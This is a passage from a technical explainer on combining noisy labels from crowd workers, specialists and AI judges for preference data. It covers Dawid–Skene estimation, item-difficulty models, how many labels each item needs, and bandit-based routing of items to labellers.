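The decomposition returns the columns of each matrix in an arbitrary order. To match each column to its true answer, Zhang and colleagues assume that each group, on average, gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. This applies the "better than chance" condition to groups instead of individuals. *Learning Mixtures of Discrete Product Distributions using Spectral Decompositions* (Jain and Oh, 2013) uses a related method without splitting the labellers into groups. It requires every true answer to occur in the data and different true answers to produce sufficiently distinct patterns of labels.

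Zhang and colleagues prove that, with enough labellers and items, a single round of EM from the spectral start gets every answer right with high probability. The errors in the confusion matrices shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of items with a given true answer that a labeller has judged, and no method can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor. They also prove that below a certain number of labellers, which depends on the labellers' average ability to tell the answers apart, every method gets a fixed share of the items wrong.

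The number of items the proof requires depends heavily on the third-best labeller. In the one-coin version it grows with 1/κ⁶, where κ is the distance between that labeller's accuracy and chance. Replacing the two crowd workers in the example with specialists would raise κ from 0.1 to 0.4 and cut this term by a factor of 4⁶, or 4,096. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so real projects may need far fewer items. But *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (Bonald and Combes, 2016) gives a lower bound on the error in any method's skill estimates, and it too depends on the three most informative workers, along with the average reliability of the whole pool, so the skill of a single outstanding specialist among weak labellers is hard to measure.

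Gao and Zhou describe how fast the errors in the inferred answers disappear. For n labellers with one-coin accuracies, they bound the error rate by

exp(−½ × n × max(ν, D))

Here ν is the average of (2p − 1)² over the labellers. D equals (2μ − 1) × ln(μ/(1 − μ)), where μ is their average accuracy, counting anyone below 50% as if their votes were reversed. The first term matters more when a few experts work among many guessers, and the second when everyone is about equally good. The lower bounds have the same form with different constants, so the error can't fall faster than exponentially in the size of the pool. These results are about large crowds, and for the specialist and two crowd workers the formula gives an error bound of about 60%, which is worse than guessing.

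Gao and Zhou's starting method infers each labeller's skill from how often they choose a given answer, which only works if one true answer is more common than the other. This is a drawback for preference data, because a developer who shuffles the order of the two responses makes "first" and "second" equally common as true answers. Every labeller's rate of choosing "first" then tends towards 50% regardless of skill. The starting method based on pairwise agreement still works when the order is shuffled.

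In practice, a majority-vote start usually does nearly as well as a spectral one. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on five crowdsourced datasets with known answers:

| Task | Labels per item | Errors, majority vote | Errors, EM from majority vote | Errors, EM from spectral start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 39 | 24.1% | 11.1% | 10.1% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 10 | 10.3% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
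| Quality of documents | 4.6 | 34.9% | 30.0% | 29.8% |
| Dog breeds | 9.1 | 19.6% | 16.7% | 16.9% |
| Relevance of search results | 5.8 | 26.9% | 15.7% | 15.9% |

On bird species, the two starts differ by one image out of 108. The improvement over majority vote is much larger, at 3 to 14 percentage points. Other methods with theoretical guarantees did worse. An algorithm by Karger, Oh and Shah got 40% of the sentence pairs wrong, and one based on a single matrix decomposition got 49% wrong, compared with 10% for majority vote. Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to idealised assumptions that real data don't meet.

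### When majority vote does as well or better

If all labellers are equally skilled, their weights are equal and the weighted vote is the same as the majority vote. Small differences in skill often don't change the result either. In a panel of three, weighting changes the verdict only if one person's weight exceeds the sum of the other two. The specialist's weight of ln 9 equals the combined weight of two labellers who are each right 75% of the time, because each of them has a weight of ln 3. If her two colleagues are both more accurate than that, they should outvote her when they both disagree with her, and estimating everyone's skill would leave all the labels unchanged.

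Majority vote fails when guessers far outnumber experts. Gao and Zhou analyse a crowd of n people in which some are always right and the rest guess. If the number of experts grows more slowly than √n, the majority vote approaches the accuracy of a coin toss as the crowd grows. With exactly √n experts, such as 20 in a crowd of 400, it is wrong about 16% of the time. The Dawid–Skene model can identify the experts by their agreement with one another, and its error rate still falls exponentially with the number of experts.

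The second example shows that the model can do worse than a majority vote. Half the labellers are right 80% of the time on one type of item and guess on the other type, and the other half have the opposite strengths. One type is rare, making up only √m of the m items. The model learns its weights almost entirely from the common type, so on the rare items it gives weight mainly to people who are guessing. For large m, there is at least a 30% chance that it gets an eighth or more of the rare items wrong, however many labellers there are. The majority vote's error falls exponentially with the number of labellers, because it counts every labeller equally.

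The running project has the same structure. Suppose that 9,000 of the pairs concern medicine and 1,000 concern law, and that doctors and lawyers judge both, with 90% accuracy in their own field and 60% outside it. A doctor is then right 87% of the time overall and a lawyer 63%, which gives them weights of 1.90 and 0.53. If three lawyers disagree with one doctor about a contract, the doctor's answer wins by 1.90 to 1.60, even though the real odds are 486 to 1 in the lawyers' favor. When the developer knows each item's field, they can simply fit a separate model for each field. Each estimate then uses less data, so there is reason to use priors or the hierarchical version for the smaller fields.

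### Difficulty, item content and several kinds of skill

The contract example violates the assumption that a labeller's error rates are the same for all items with the same true answer. Three extensions of the model relax this assumption in different ways.

**Item difficulty.** In 2009, Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, gave every item a difficulty as well as giving every labeller a skill. The chance that a labeller with skill α is right about an item is

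P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

where 1/β is the item's difficulty. A negative α describes someone who tends to get answers backwards. In the running project, the AI judge is right on 85% of the easier pairs and 60% of the hardest. If its skill is α = 1, this means that β is about 1.73 for the easier pairs and 0.41 for the hardest. A labeller with twice the skill would be right 97% and 69% of the time. EM estimates the skills, difficulties and answers together.

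Whitehill and colleagues tested the model on 1,000 simulated items, half easy and half hard, with 50 labellers. Everyone got the easy items right. On the hard ones, good labellers were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. The model, which accounts for item difficulty, got 4.5% of the answers wrong, compared with 8.4% for Dawid–Skene and 11.2% for majority vote. These errors fit a crowd with 25 bad labellers for each good one. The paper gives the reverse ratio, but majority vote would almost never be wrong with that crowd. On 160 real photographs of smiles, which crowd workers classified as spontaneous or social, the model matched the experts' labels on 78% and majority vote did so on 72%, a difference of ten photographs.

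In this model, making an item harder only moves a labeller's accuracy towards 50%. Some items mislead most people, for example when a fluent answer contains a subtle mistake, and even competent labellers may be right less than half the time on these items. The formula can't represent this for a labeller with a positive α. It also can't represent a labeller who favours the first answer.

Raykar and colleagues add **a classifier** that predicts the true answer from the item itself. In the E-step, the classifier's prediction for each item replaces the class frequency π. The M-step then retrains the classifier on the new answer probabilities. The prediction works like an extra vote. If the classifier gives the first answer a 70% chance of being better, it adds ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 to that answer's score, slightly more than the combined votes of two crowd workers who are each right 60% of the time.

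They tested this on 2,115 regions from mammograms with biopsy results, using simulated radiologists. The measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen malignant region gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. With one expert and seven novices, the inferred labels reached an AUC of 0.967, against 0.872 for the majority vote. In another comparison, learning the classifier and the labels together gave an AUC of 0.972, against 0.921 for inferring the labels first. The simulated radiologists followed the model's assumptions exactly, which favours the method. With four real radiologists and 75 breast lesions, the inferred labels reached 0.944, only slightly above the majority vote's 0.937, although the classifier trained on them improved from 0.828 to 0.879.

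For preference data, a reward model could serve as the classifier. But it may learn a bias that labellers share, such as a preference for longer answers, and its vote would then make the favoured answer look even more certain.

**Several dimensions of skill.** In 2010, Welinder, Branson and colleagues, in *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds*, represented each item as a point in a space with several dimensions, such as the visual features that distinguish one bird from another. Each labeller has a set of weights on those features, a threshold for saying yes and a level of random noise:

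P(yes) = Φ((w · x − τ) / σ)

Here x is the item's position, w the labeller's weights, τ the threshold and σ the noise, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. The weights describe what a labeller pays attention to, and the threshold describes their bias towards yes or no. Items near the boundary between the classes are hard for everyone, while others are hard only for labellers who use the wrong features.

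For each of 240 photographs, Welinder and colleagues asked 40 crowd workers whether it showed a duck. Fitting their model revealed three groups of workers. One separated ducks from everything else, another also counted grebes as ducks, and the third counted both grebes and geese as ducks. The model labelled 75.4% of the images correctly, compared with 68.3% for majority vote and 60.4% for the model of Whitehill and colleagues. The errors were systematic, and Whitehill's model, which uses one number for each worker's skill and one for each image's difficulty, did worse than majority vote, which doesn't estimate skill.

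A model like this could in principle separate doctors from lawyers even if no one has marked which items are medical. But each added dimension requires more labels, and finding two groups doesn't show which of them is right.

### Agreement compared with gold items

Gold items measure accuracy directly. They work even with a single labeller, and they expose mistakes that the whole pool shares. Agreement between labellers can be measured on every item that several people have judged, so it can draw on thousands of labels when a developer may have only a few dozen gold items. How well it measures a labeller's skill depends on who else judged the same items.

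Suppose the specialist and the two crowd workers all judge the project's 10,000 pairs. The agreement formula then estimates her accuracy with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Her answers to 37 gold items would give an equally precise estimate. The formula is imprecise here because the crowd workers agree with each other at a rate so close to chance that small random errors in the measured rate change the result a great deal. With 1,000 pairs, there is about a one in ten chance that they agree less than half the time, and the formula then gives no estimate.

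The estimate is much better when her colleagues are two other specialists in her field. One thousand shared pairs then give a standard error of 1.1 points, as precise as about 700 gold items. In a large pool, estimating accuracy without the answers is nearly as precise as estimating it with them. Gao and Zhou prove that, as the numbers of labellers and items grow, the standard error of an estimated accuracy approaches √(p(1 − p)/m) for m items, the same as if the developer knew all m answers. Like the other calculations here, this assumes that labellers' errors are independent.

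A developer can also combine gold items and ordinary items in one model. Whitehill and colleagues fix the probability of the known answer close to 1 for each gold item and let EM estimate everything else. The gold items then help keep the model from swapping right and wrong answers, and the ordinary items make the estimates more precise. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) instead starts from the labelled items and considers how to use a limited number of known answers on a panel of AI judges, either to correct every judge's scores or to choose a smaller panel.

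Using a specialist's labels in place of gold items makes other labellers look less accurate than they are. If the specialist is right 90% of the time and the AI judge 80%, and their errors are independent, they agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the items. A developer who treated the specialist's answers as the truth would therefore put the judge's accuracy at 74%. The developer can correct this figure with a separate estimate of the specialist's accuracy, p. The agreement rate minus the disagreement rate is 0.48, and dividing it by the specialist's 2p − 1, which is 0.8, gives 0.6. This is the judge's own value of 2p − 1, which corresponds to an accuracy of 80%.

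## Deciding how many labels each item needs

Once the developer has estimated how accurate the labellers are, the next decision is how many of them should judge each item. The usual remedy for weak labels is repeated labelling, in which several people judge the same item and the developer combines their answers. If 2N + 1 labellers are each right with probability p and make their errors independently, the majority is right with probability

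Σ (i = 0 to N) C(2N + 1, i) × p^(2N + 1 − i) × (1 − p)^i

Here i is the number of wrong labels, and C(2N + 1, i) counts the ways of choosing who gives them. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, use this formula to compare the benefit of extra labels at different skill levels:

| Accuracy of each labeller | 3 labels | 5 labels | 11 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% |
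| 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 99% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% | almost 100% |

Extra votes from weaker labellers can also reduce accuracy, as when the majority verdict of the specialist and two crowd workers was less accurate than the specialist's own.

In the running project, it takes 41 crowd votes at $1 each before the majority is right as often as one specialist, who costs $30. The comparison depends on how much accuracy the developer wants:

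| Accuracy | Specialists | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 ($30) | 41 ($41) |
| 97.2% | 3 ($90) | about 90 ($90) |
| 99.1% | 5 ($150) | about 140 ($140) |

As the target rises, the number of crowd votes needed to replace one specialist vote falls from 41 towards 25, so crowd workers eventually become cheaper than specialists. If crowd workers shared misconceptions, more of their votes would be needed.

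### A second label or a new item

A developer collecting training data can spend the next dollar on a second label for an old item or a first label for a new one. Sheng and colleagues tested both options on 12 standard datasets. They simulated labellers by flipping some of the true labels at random and trained a classifier on the result.

Relabelling existing items sometimes improved a classifier more than adding new ones, even when new items were free. This happened on a mushroom dataset when 100 items were already labelled and labels were right 60% of the time, but adding new items was better when only 50 were labelled and labels were right 80% of the time. Relabelling corrects little when the labels are already fairly accurate, and a classifier trained on few examples can still learn a lot from new ones.

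Repeated labelling looks better when the items themselves cost money. If preparing an item costs as much as three labels, an item with five labels costs as much as eight labels and an item with one label costs as much as four, so the same budget buys half as many five-label items as one-label items. With 60% accurate labels, using five labels per item still produced the better classifier on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other.

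For preference data, the cost of an item depends on who writes it. A language model can write a pair of answers for a cent or two, which is negligible next to a $1 crowd label. A question that a specialist spent hours writing is expensive enough to justify several labels.

Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, make the case for labelling each item once. The usual EM algorithm can't estimate skill from such data and concludes that everyone is perfect. Khetan and colleagues instead use the model in training as a second opinion:

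1. Train a model on the raw labels.
2. Estimate each worker's confusion matrix by comparing their labels with the model's predictions.
3. Use those estimates to weight the labels, and train the model again.

"Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data" proves that, above a certain level of worker quality, labelling many items once is better than labelling fewer items several times. Its experiments on image datasets support this when unlabelled items cost almost nothing. The method estimates workers' skill from how often they agree with the trained model, so it needs workers who each label many items and a model that can learn the right pattern despite the noise. If a reward model learned a shared bias towards long answers, the method would rate the workers with that bias as skilled.

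Single labels are common in preference data. MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons, has two expert and two crowd labels for each, but *ResponseRank* (2025) describes drawing one of the four at random to imitate typical RLHF data collection. However, new items with poor labels may add little. In an experiment for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a small starting set brought almost no improvement, while adding curated pairs helped.

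The number of labels an item needs also depends on what the labels are for. Mistakes in training labels can average out across many similar items. In a test set or a set of gold items, each wrong label causes answers to that item to be scored incorrectly, and adding new items doesn't correct it.

### Why uncertainty is a poor guide on its own

If some items need more labels than others, the developer has to decide which ones. Active learning, the branch of machine learning that studies which examples to label, has a standard method called uncertainty sampling. It selects the item on which the current model's prediction is closest to 50%.

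Uncertainty sampling gives the same priority to all items with predictions equally close to 50%, but a prediction can be close to 50% for two reasons. The model may have seen few similar items, as with a question about a rare drug interaction, and a label is then informative. The other reason is that informed people may disagree, as they might on whether an answer is too blunt, in which case another label adds little.

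Measuring uncertainty from the labels causes a similar problem. Sheng and colleagues tried giving extra labels to the items with the highest entropy, meaning those whose votes were most evenly split. This helped at first, but later did worse than giving every item the same number of labels, because most of the new labels went to a small set of items. If labellers are 60% accurate, an item with 600 votes for one answer and 400 for the other is practically settled, but its entropy stays high however many more votes it gets. An item with three identical votes from the same labellers has zero entropy, so the rule never selects it again, even though the votes are wrong 23% of the time.

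A better measure is the probability that the current majority is wrong. Sheng and colleagues start by treating every long-run share of votes for an answer as equally likely, then update those probabilities with each vote. After three votes to none, the chance that the majority is wrong is 6%. After two to one it is 31%, and after 600 to 400 it is less than one in a billion.

They compared this measure with the model's own uncertainty, and with a combined score that is high only when both are high. These are the average accuracies of the trained classifiers over the 12 datasets, with 60% accurate labels:

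| How the next item is chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Every item in turn | 73.7% |
| Uncertainty from the labels | 76.4% |
| Uncertainty of the model | 78.8% |
| Both combined | 79.5% |

Model uncertainty alone did worse than labelling every item in turn on two datasets, while the combined score beat that baseline on all 12. But the simulated labellers were equally accurate on every item, so the experiment included no items on which informed people would disagree. On such an item, neither measure would reliably fall, and using the combined score could lead to repeated requests for more labels.

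### How the number of labels depends on the crowd

Karger and colleagues work out how many labels an item needs when the workers' skills vary and the developer doesn't know them. They summarise the quality of a crowd as

q = average of (2p − 1)² over the workers

This is the same quantity as ν in Gao and Zhou's bound. It is 1 if everyone is always right and 0 if everyone guesses. In the running project it is 0.2² = 0.04 for crowd workers and 0.8² = 0.64 for specialists in their own field. To bring the share of wrong answers down to ε, each item needs on the order of

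(1/q) × ln(1/ε)

labels.

The factor 1/q comes from comparing the right answer's average lead with the random variation in that lead. If n people with accuracy p vote, the right answer leads by n(2p − 1) votes on average, and chance typically shifts the lead by about √n votes. The average lead exceeds this shift once n is larger than about 1/(2p − 1)². After that, every additional 1/(2p − 1)² votes divide the error rate by a roughly constant factor, which gives the logarithm.

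The formula describes how the number of labels needed grows, but its constants are loose. For q = 0.04 and a 10% error rate, Karger and colleagues' lower limit is about 20 labels per item, and they prove that about 2,400 are enough. The figure of 41 for the project's crowd falls between these two numbers.

Reaching this rate requires weighting the workers by skill. Majority voting can need on the order of 1/q² labels per item. If a tenth of the workers are always right and the rest guess, that is 100 labels per item rather than 10, before constants and the logarithm. To learn the weights, the developer has to give each worker enough items, and the proof requires at least 1 + 1/q, which is 26 for the project's crowd. In a test with 28 Mechanical Turk workers and 50 questions about colours, q was about 0.175, and the weighted method began to beat majority voting at around eight labels per question.

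The developer doesn't have to know q in advance. Karger and colleagues suggest assuming q is 1/2, labelling every item in two separate runs, and comparing the results. If the runs disagree too often, the developer halves the assumed q and tries again. This procedure raises the total cost only by a constant factor.

### Why adaptive allocation gains little from strangers

In adaptive allocation, the developer looks at the labels received so far before assigning the next one. Karger and colleagues prove that when workers are anonymous and don't come back, this doesn't improve on the (1/q) × ln(1/ε) scaling of a plan fixed in advance.

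Every new worker is then a random draw from the same crowd. By the time the developer learns that a worker is unusually skilled, that worker has left, so the developer can use that knowledge only to weight answers already paid for. The developer can still choose which items the next worker sees, but Karger and colleagues also assume that all items are equally hard, so no item is known to need many more labels than the rest.

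The result applies to the worst possible mix of workers for a given q, and adaptive allocation does help with some other mixes. If some workers are always right and the rest guess, the developer can split 10,000 items into 100 batches of 100 and give each batch to new workers until two of them agree on every item. Two people who guess would almost never agree on all 100, so the matching answers are almost certainly right. The method fails if even the best workers make occasional mistakes, because two good workers will then rarely agree on all 100 items.

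The theorem also allows savings by a constant factor. In the running project, each crowd vote multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. A lead of six votes therefore gives odds of 1.5⁶, or about 11 to 1, whatever the total number of votes. If the developer stops at that lead, the answer is right 92% of the time and takes about 25 votes on average. That costs about $25 per pair, less than the specialist's $30, while a fixed 41 votes cost more than the specialist.

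This works only if the crowd is 60% accurate on the pair being labelled. If crowd workers can only guess, the same rule takes 36 votes on average and picks an answer at random, which the developer would record as 92% certain.

Karger and colleagues conclude that adaptive allocation can reach its potential only with a reliable reputation system for workers. Developers collecting AI feedback can build one because they can reuse the same specialists and AI judges. The pipeline in *TaP* (2025), for example, has at least five language models label every pair. Developers can use what they learn about such a labeller on one item to guide the next assignment, which makes choosing among known labellers worthwhile.

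Karger and colleagues also advise a buyer choosing between crowds with different prices to use the one with the highest q per dollar. For the project, q per dollar is 0.04 for crowd workers and 0.64/30 = 0.021 for specialists, which favours the crowd. But the rule leaves out constant factors, so it gives the wrong choice at 90% accuracy, where one specialist is cheaper than 41 crowd workers. The AI judge would score 0.36/0.02 = 18, but asking it the same question repeatedly doesn't produce independent votes.

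### Items of unequal difficulty

Adaptive allocation can save much more when items differ in difficulty, even if workers never return. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing*, prove this by adding difficulty to Karger and colleagues' model. Let θ be the share of perfectly reliable labellers who would choose the first answer. The measure of difficulty is

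λ = (2θ − 1)²

λ is 1 for an item on which everyone would agree and 0 for an item that would split people evenly, so a lower value means a harder item. A labeller with accuracy p reports their impression of the item with probability p and the opposite otherwise. The noise from the item and the noise from the labeller multiply, and an item needs on the order of 1/(λq) × ln(1/ε) labels.

In one of Khetan and Oh's example distributions, λ is 0.64 for 40% of the items, 0.36 for another 40%, and 0.04 for the remaining 20%. If the developer knew which were which, the sensible plan would be to give each item labels in proportion to 1/λ:

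| Split among reliable labellers | λ | Share of items | Relative number of labels per item | Share of all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–10 | 0.64 | 40% | 1.6 | 9% |
| 80–20 | 0.36 | 40% | 2.8 | 16% |
| 60–40 | 0.04 | 20% | 25 | 74% |

The average is 0.4/0.64 + 0.4/0.36 + 0.2/0.04 = 6.74 units per item. Its inverse, 0.148, is the harmonic mean of λ. A plan fixed in advance can't vary the amount by item, so every item must get the 25 units that the hardest ones need. Adjusting the amount to each item therefore reduces the total by a factor of 25/6.74, or about 3.7.

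Khetan and Oh prove that the harmonic mean of the λ values determines the budget necessary for any method, adaptive or not, and that the smallest λ determines it for plans fixed in advance. Adaptive allocation therefore reduces the necessary budget here by a factor of 0.148/0.04 = 3.7, up to constant factors.

Their algorithm needs to know only roughly how difficulty is distributed across items, not how difficult each one is. It gives every item a few labels, accepts the answers that pass a confidence threshold, and sends the rest to new workers, with more labels per item in later rounds. They prove that it needs at most a constant factor more labels than the minimum, provided there are many items and an oracle supplies the average difficulty of those remaining. The constants in the proofs are large enough to cancel a 3.7-fold saving, so simulations are a better guide to the practical benefit.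 In a simulation with 1,800 items and λ equally likely to be 1, 1/4 or 1/16, the adaptive method estimated average difficulty from the labels instead of using an oracle. It reached a 0.2% error rate with about 180 labels per item, compared with 360 for the fixed plan.

Very hard items can still use up the budget. On an item with a 60–40 split, crowd workers who are 60% accurate on clear items would be right only 52% of the time. A majority vote would need about 1,000 labels, costing $1,000, to be right 90% of the time. This model, like the difficulty model of Whitehill and colleagues, also can't represent an item that misleads most of the reliable labellers.

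### The optimistic knowledge gradient

When the budget is too small to settle every item, the developer needs a rule for choosing which item gets the next label. Chen, Lin and Zhou (2014), in *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling*, propose one called the optimistic knowledge gradient. It uses the same kind of probability as Sheng and colleagues' measure of label uncertainty, but scores each item by how much one more label could raise confidence in its answer.

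Take three items with five votes between them. The changes are in percentage points:

| Votes so far | Confidence in the leading answer | If the next vote is for the first answer | If it is for the second | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–0 | 87.5% | +6.25 | −18.75 | 0 |
| 1–1 | 50% | +18.75 | +18.75 | +18.75 |
| 1–0 | 75% | +12.5 | −25 | 0 |

The plain knowledge gradient picks the item with the largest expected change. Here that is the tied item, which is the best choice when there is money for only one more label. Suppose the new vote makes it 2–1. The expected change is now zero for all three items, because one more vote can create a tie but can't put the trailing answer ahead. If the rule handles equal expected changes by taking the first item on the list, it will request labels for that item forever.

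The optimistic version uses the better of the two possible outcomes instead of the average. After the vote that makes the second item 2–1, the best outcome is +12.5 for that item and for the 1–0 item, and +6.25 for the 2–0 item, so the next label goes to one of the two less certain items. The possible gain shrinks as votes accumulate but never reaches zero, so every item eventually gets more labels. Chen and colleagues prove that with an unlimited budget the rule finds every right answer, provided most of the crowd would choose it. The calculation is fast enough for large projects.

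They simulated 21 items whose values of θ ran in equal steps from 0 to 1. With an average of five labels per item, the rule gave fewer labels to the most evenly split items than to moderately difficult ones, such as the item at θ = 0.4, where a few votes were more likely to settle the answer. With an average of 50, the item at exactly 50–50 received the most labels, since the others no longer needed them. With a large budget, the rule therefore wastes labels on evenly split items, as uncertainty sampling does.

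The rule starts by treating all values of θ as equally likely. This worked well in the simulations unless one answer was right far more often than the other. A developer can avoid that imbalance in preference data by shuffling the order of the two responses. Chen and colleagues also extend the rule to choose a known worker along with each item, but they have no proof that this version always finds the right answers.

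The developer still has to set a maximum number of labels per item. In the running project, a pair split 16–14 after 30 crowd votes has already cost as much as a specialist's judgement. More crowd votes are unlikely to settle it cheaply, so the developer should check whether the pair has a right answer and, if it does, send it to a specialist.

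## Choosing which labeller gets which item

Sending a pair to a specialist helps much more if the specialist knows the field. In the running project, the AI judge is right on only 60% of the hardest 2,000 pairs, so these are the ones to send. If specialists keep their usual accuracy on hard pairs, those from the matching field will be right on 90%. Specialists picked at random would again be right on only 70%, because one in three comes from the right field. Either plan costs about $60,000:

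| Who judges the hardest 2,000 pairs | Right on those pairs | Right on all 10,000 | Cost of each extra right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 1,200 | 8,000 | – |
| Random specialist | 1,400 | 8,200 | $300 |
| Matching specialist | 1,800 | 8,600 | $100 |

Matching items to labellers is easy when diplomas show what each labeller knows, but harder with forty crowd workers or a dozen AI judges whose strengths nobody has recorded. Routing methods differ mainly in what they assume about those strengths.

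### One skill score per worker

A developer who doesn't know the workers has to spend some labels on finding out who is good (exploration) and wants to spend the rest on the best people found (exploitation). IEThresh, a method that Donmez and colleagues published in 2009, handles both with a single score. Zhang, Ma and Sugiyama (2018), in *Bandit-Based Task Assignment for Heterogeneous Crowdsourcing*, set out the rule. A worker earns 1 when their label matches the majority vote and 0 otherwise, and the score is the upper end of a confidence interval for their average:

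score = m + t × s / √n

Here m is the worker's average, s the standard deviation of their 1s and 0s, and n the number of labels they have given. The factor t comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 2 unless n is small. Each new item goes to every worker whose score is at least a set fraction of the highest score.

Suppose that fraction is 0.8. One worker has matched the majority on 9 items out of 10, another on 6 out of 10, and a third on 60 out of 100. Their scores are 1.13, 0.97 and 0.70, and the cut-off is 0.90. The method keeps asking the second worker, whose true rate could still be high, and drops the third, who has the same average but a longer record.

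IEThresh assumes that each worker has one skill level. If the running project's three fields are equally large, every specialist is right 70% of the time overall, and the method has no basis for choosing between them. If nine pairs in ten are medical, the lawyers score much worse overall, so IEThresh would drop them and send contracts to doctors. Other methods that ignore the item's content have the same flaw. Thompson sampling, a popular way to choose between AI models, learns only each model's average accuracy if it pools all queries, according to *Alliance of Stochastic Routing and Reinforcement Fusion for Multi-Model Reasoning* (2026).

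### Skill that depends on the kind of item

Ho, Jabbari and Vaughan (2013) let a worker's skill vary from task to task. Workers arrive one at a time, and the buyer must assign items to each one before knowing who will come next. Ho and colleagues used a primal–dual method to choose the items. The primal problem is to buy as few labels as possible while collecting enough information to settle every item. A label from someone with accuracy p on an item adds (2p − 1)², the quantity that Karger and colleagues average over a crowd. The dual problem gives a weight to the information each item still lacks. An arriving worker gets the items for which their labels add the most weighted information.

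In the running project, a $30 label adds 0.64 units of information if it comes from a matching specialist and 0.04 if it comes from an outsider, so a unit costs $47 from the specialist and $750 from the outsider. Suppose doctors are plentiful, but lawyers are so scarce that outsiders have to judge some of the contracts. The price of a unit is then $47 on medical pairs and $750 on contracts. If someone trained in both fields arrives, her label is worth 0.64 × $47 = $30 on a medical pair and 0.64 × $750 = $480 on a contract, so she should get the contracts. A rule based on accuracy alone could not choose between the two, because she is 90% accurate on both. The developer has to estimate the prices from the workers seen so far, and the skills from gold items or earlier labels.

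Zhang and colleagues treat assignment as a contextual bandit. In a bandit problem, someone chooses repeatedly among options and learns what an option pays only by trying it. "Contextual" means that each round comes with some visible information, which here is the item's type. At the start, every worker labels a few items of each type, and the method counts how often each one disagrees with the majority. It then repeats four steps:

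1. Pick the item whose weighted vote is closest to a tie.
2. Draw a worker at random, with probability proportional to e^(−ηL). L is the worker's running total of disagreements on items of that type, and η is a learning rate that shrinks over time.
3. Add the new label to the weighted vote.
4. If the worker disagrees with the result, raise L by 1 divided by the probability of having drawn that worker.

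The division in the last step corrects for how rarely the method selects some workers. A worker with a one in ten chance of selection gets 10 points for a disagreement, so L estimates the total they would have if they had judged every item. The first step has the same drawback as uncertainty sampling on items where informed people disagree. The scores can also become biased because they help decide who judges what.

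Zhang and colleagues compare their method with always using the best worker for each type. They prove that the number of extra disagreements grows no faster than the square root of the number of labels, so the average per label shrinks towards zero. But this guarantee is weak for a project of ordinary size. With 30 specialists, three fields and 10,000 labels, the upper bound is about 3,500 extra disagreements, whereas picking specialists at random would cause about 2,000 extra mistakes. The bound is lower than the figure for random choice only above roughly 30,000 labels.

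Simulations are more encouraging. In one version, workers had the same accuracies as the running project's specialists, 90% on one type of item and 60% on the others. Almost every method did well there, because the budget allowed up to 15 labels per item and the extra votes made up for poor matching. Few developers would buy 15 labels per item at $30 each. The bandit had a clearer advantage in the six settings where workers guessed outside their own type or were right only 30% of the time on one type. It beat the alternatives in all six. IEThresh did poorly in every simulation, worse even than assigning workers at random.

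The bandit also did best on 204 real questions about sports or about make-up and cooking, though an algorithm filled in the answers workers hadn't given. In the simulations, giving each worker one trial item of each type was enough to improve the results. These trials would cost $2,700 for 30 specialists and three fields, so a developer should look at the specialists' qualifications first.

### Choosing the item and the labeller together

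These bandits need someone to sort the items into types. In their 2011 work on active learning from crowds, Yan and colleagues instead estimated each labeller's accuracy from the item's features, and used the estimates to choose an item and a labeller at the same time.

Choosing the item and the labeller separately can waste money. Suppose the current model gives the first answer in one pair a 50% chance of being better, and the only labeller available for that pair is right 60% of the time. In another pair, the model gives the first answer a 70% chance, and a labeller with 90% accuracy is available. Uncertainty sampling would pick the first pair, where a label raises the expected chance of identifying the better answer from 50% to 60%. A label on the second pair would raise it from 70% to 90%. The most uncertain item may also be one that no available labeller can judge.

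### Labellers who make more mistakes on close calls

Research on reward models usually describes skill in another way. A Boltzmann-rational labeller, whose mistakes become rarer as the gap in quality grows, follows the Bradley–Terry formula with one extra number, β:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(U(A) − U(B))))

U is the true value, or utility, of an answer, and β is the labeller's rationality. A labeller with β = 0 guesses, and one with a very large β almost always chooses the better answer. Setting β = 1 for everyone gives the Bradley–Terry model, so a developer who fits that model to pooled choices assumes that all labellers are equally rational. The formula has the same form as the difficulty model of Whitehill and colleagues, except that β now belongs to the labeller and the utility gap replaces the item's easiness. If the utility gap is 1, the running project's specialists would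 have a β of ln 9 = 2.2 in their own field and ln 1.5 = 0.41 outside it.

In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) let β vary with the comparison as well as the labeller. They trained simulated robots on comparisons made by four synthetic labellers, each most reliable about one region of the robot's possible behaviour. A walking robot earned an average final reward of 259 when a random labeller judged each comparison, and 890 when the labeller most expert in it did. For balancing a pole on a cart, the figures were 396 and 756. Each figure is an average of only five runs. The improvement in walking is far larger than the variation between runs, but the improvement in balancing could partly be luck.

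The router in this experiment was given every teacher's true β for every comparison. Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge that nobody has this information about real people. The result therefore shows the gain from perfect knowledge of skill, and a router that has to estimate skill would gain less.

### Why a less reliable labeller can be more informative

Asking the most rational labeller every time isn't always the best rule. A reward model has to learn how much better one answer is than another, and a labeller who never makes mistakes reveals only which one is better. These are the chances of choosing the better answer when the utility gap is 1 and when it is 3:

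| Labeller's β | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 60% | 77% |
| 1 | 73% | 95% |
| 2.2 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% |

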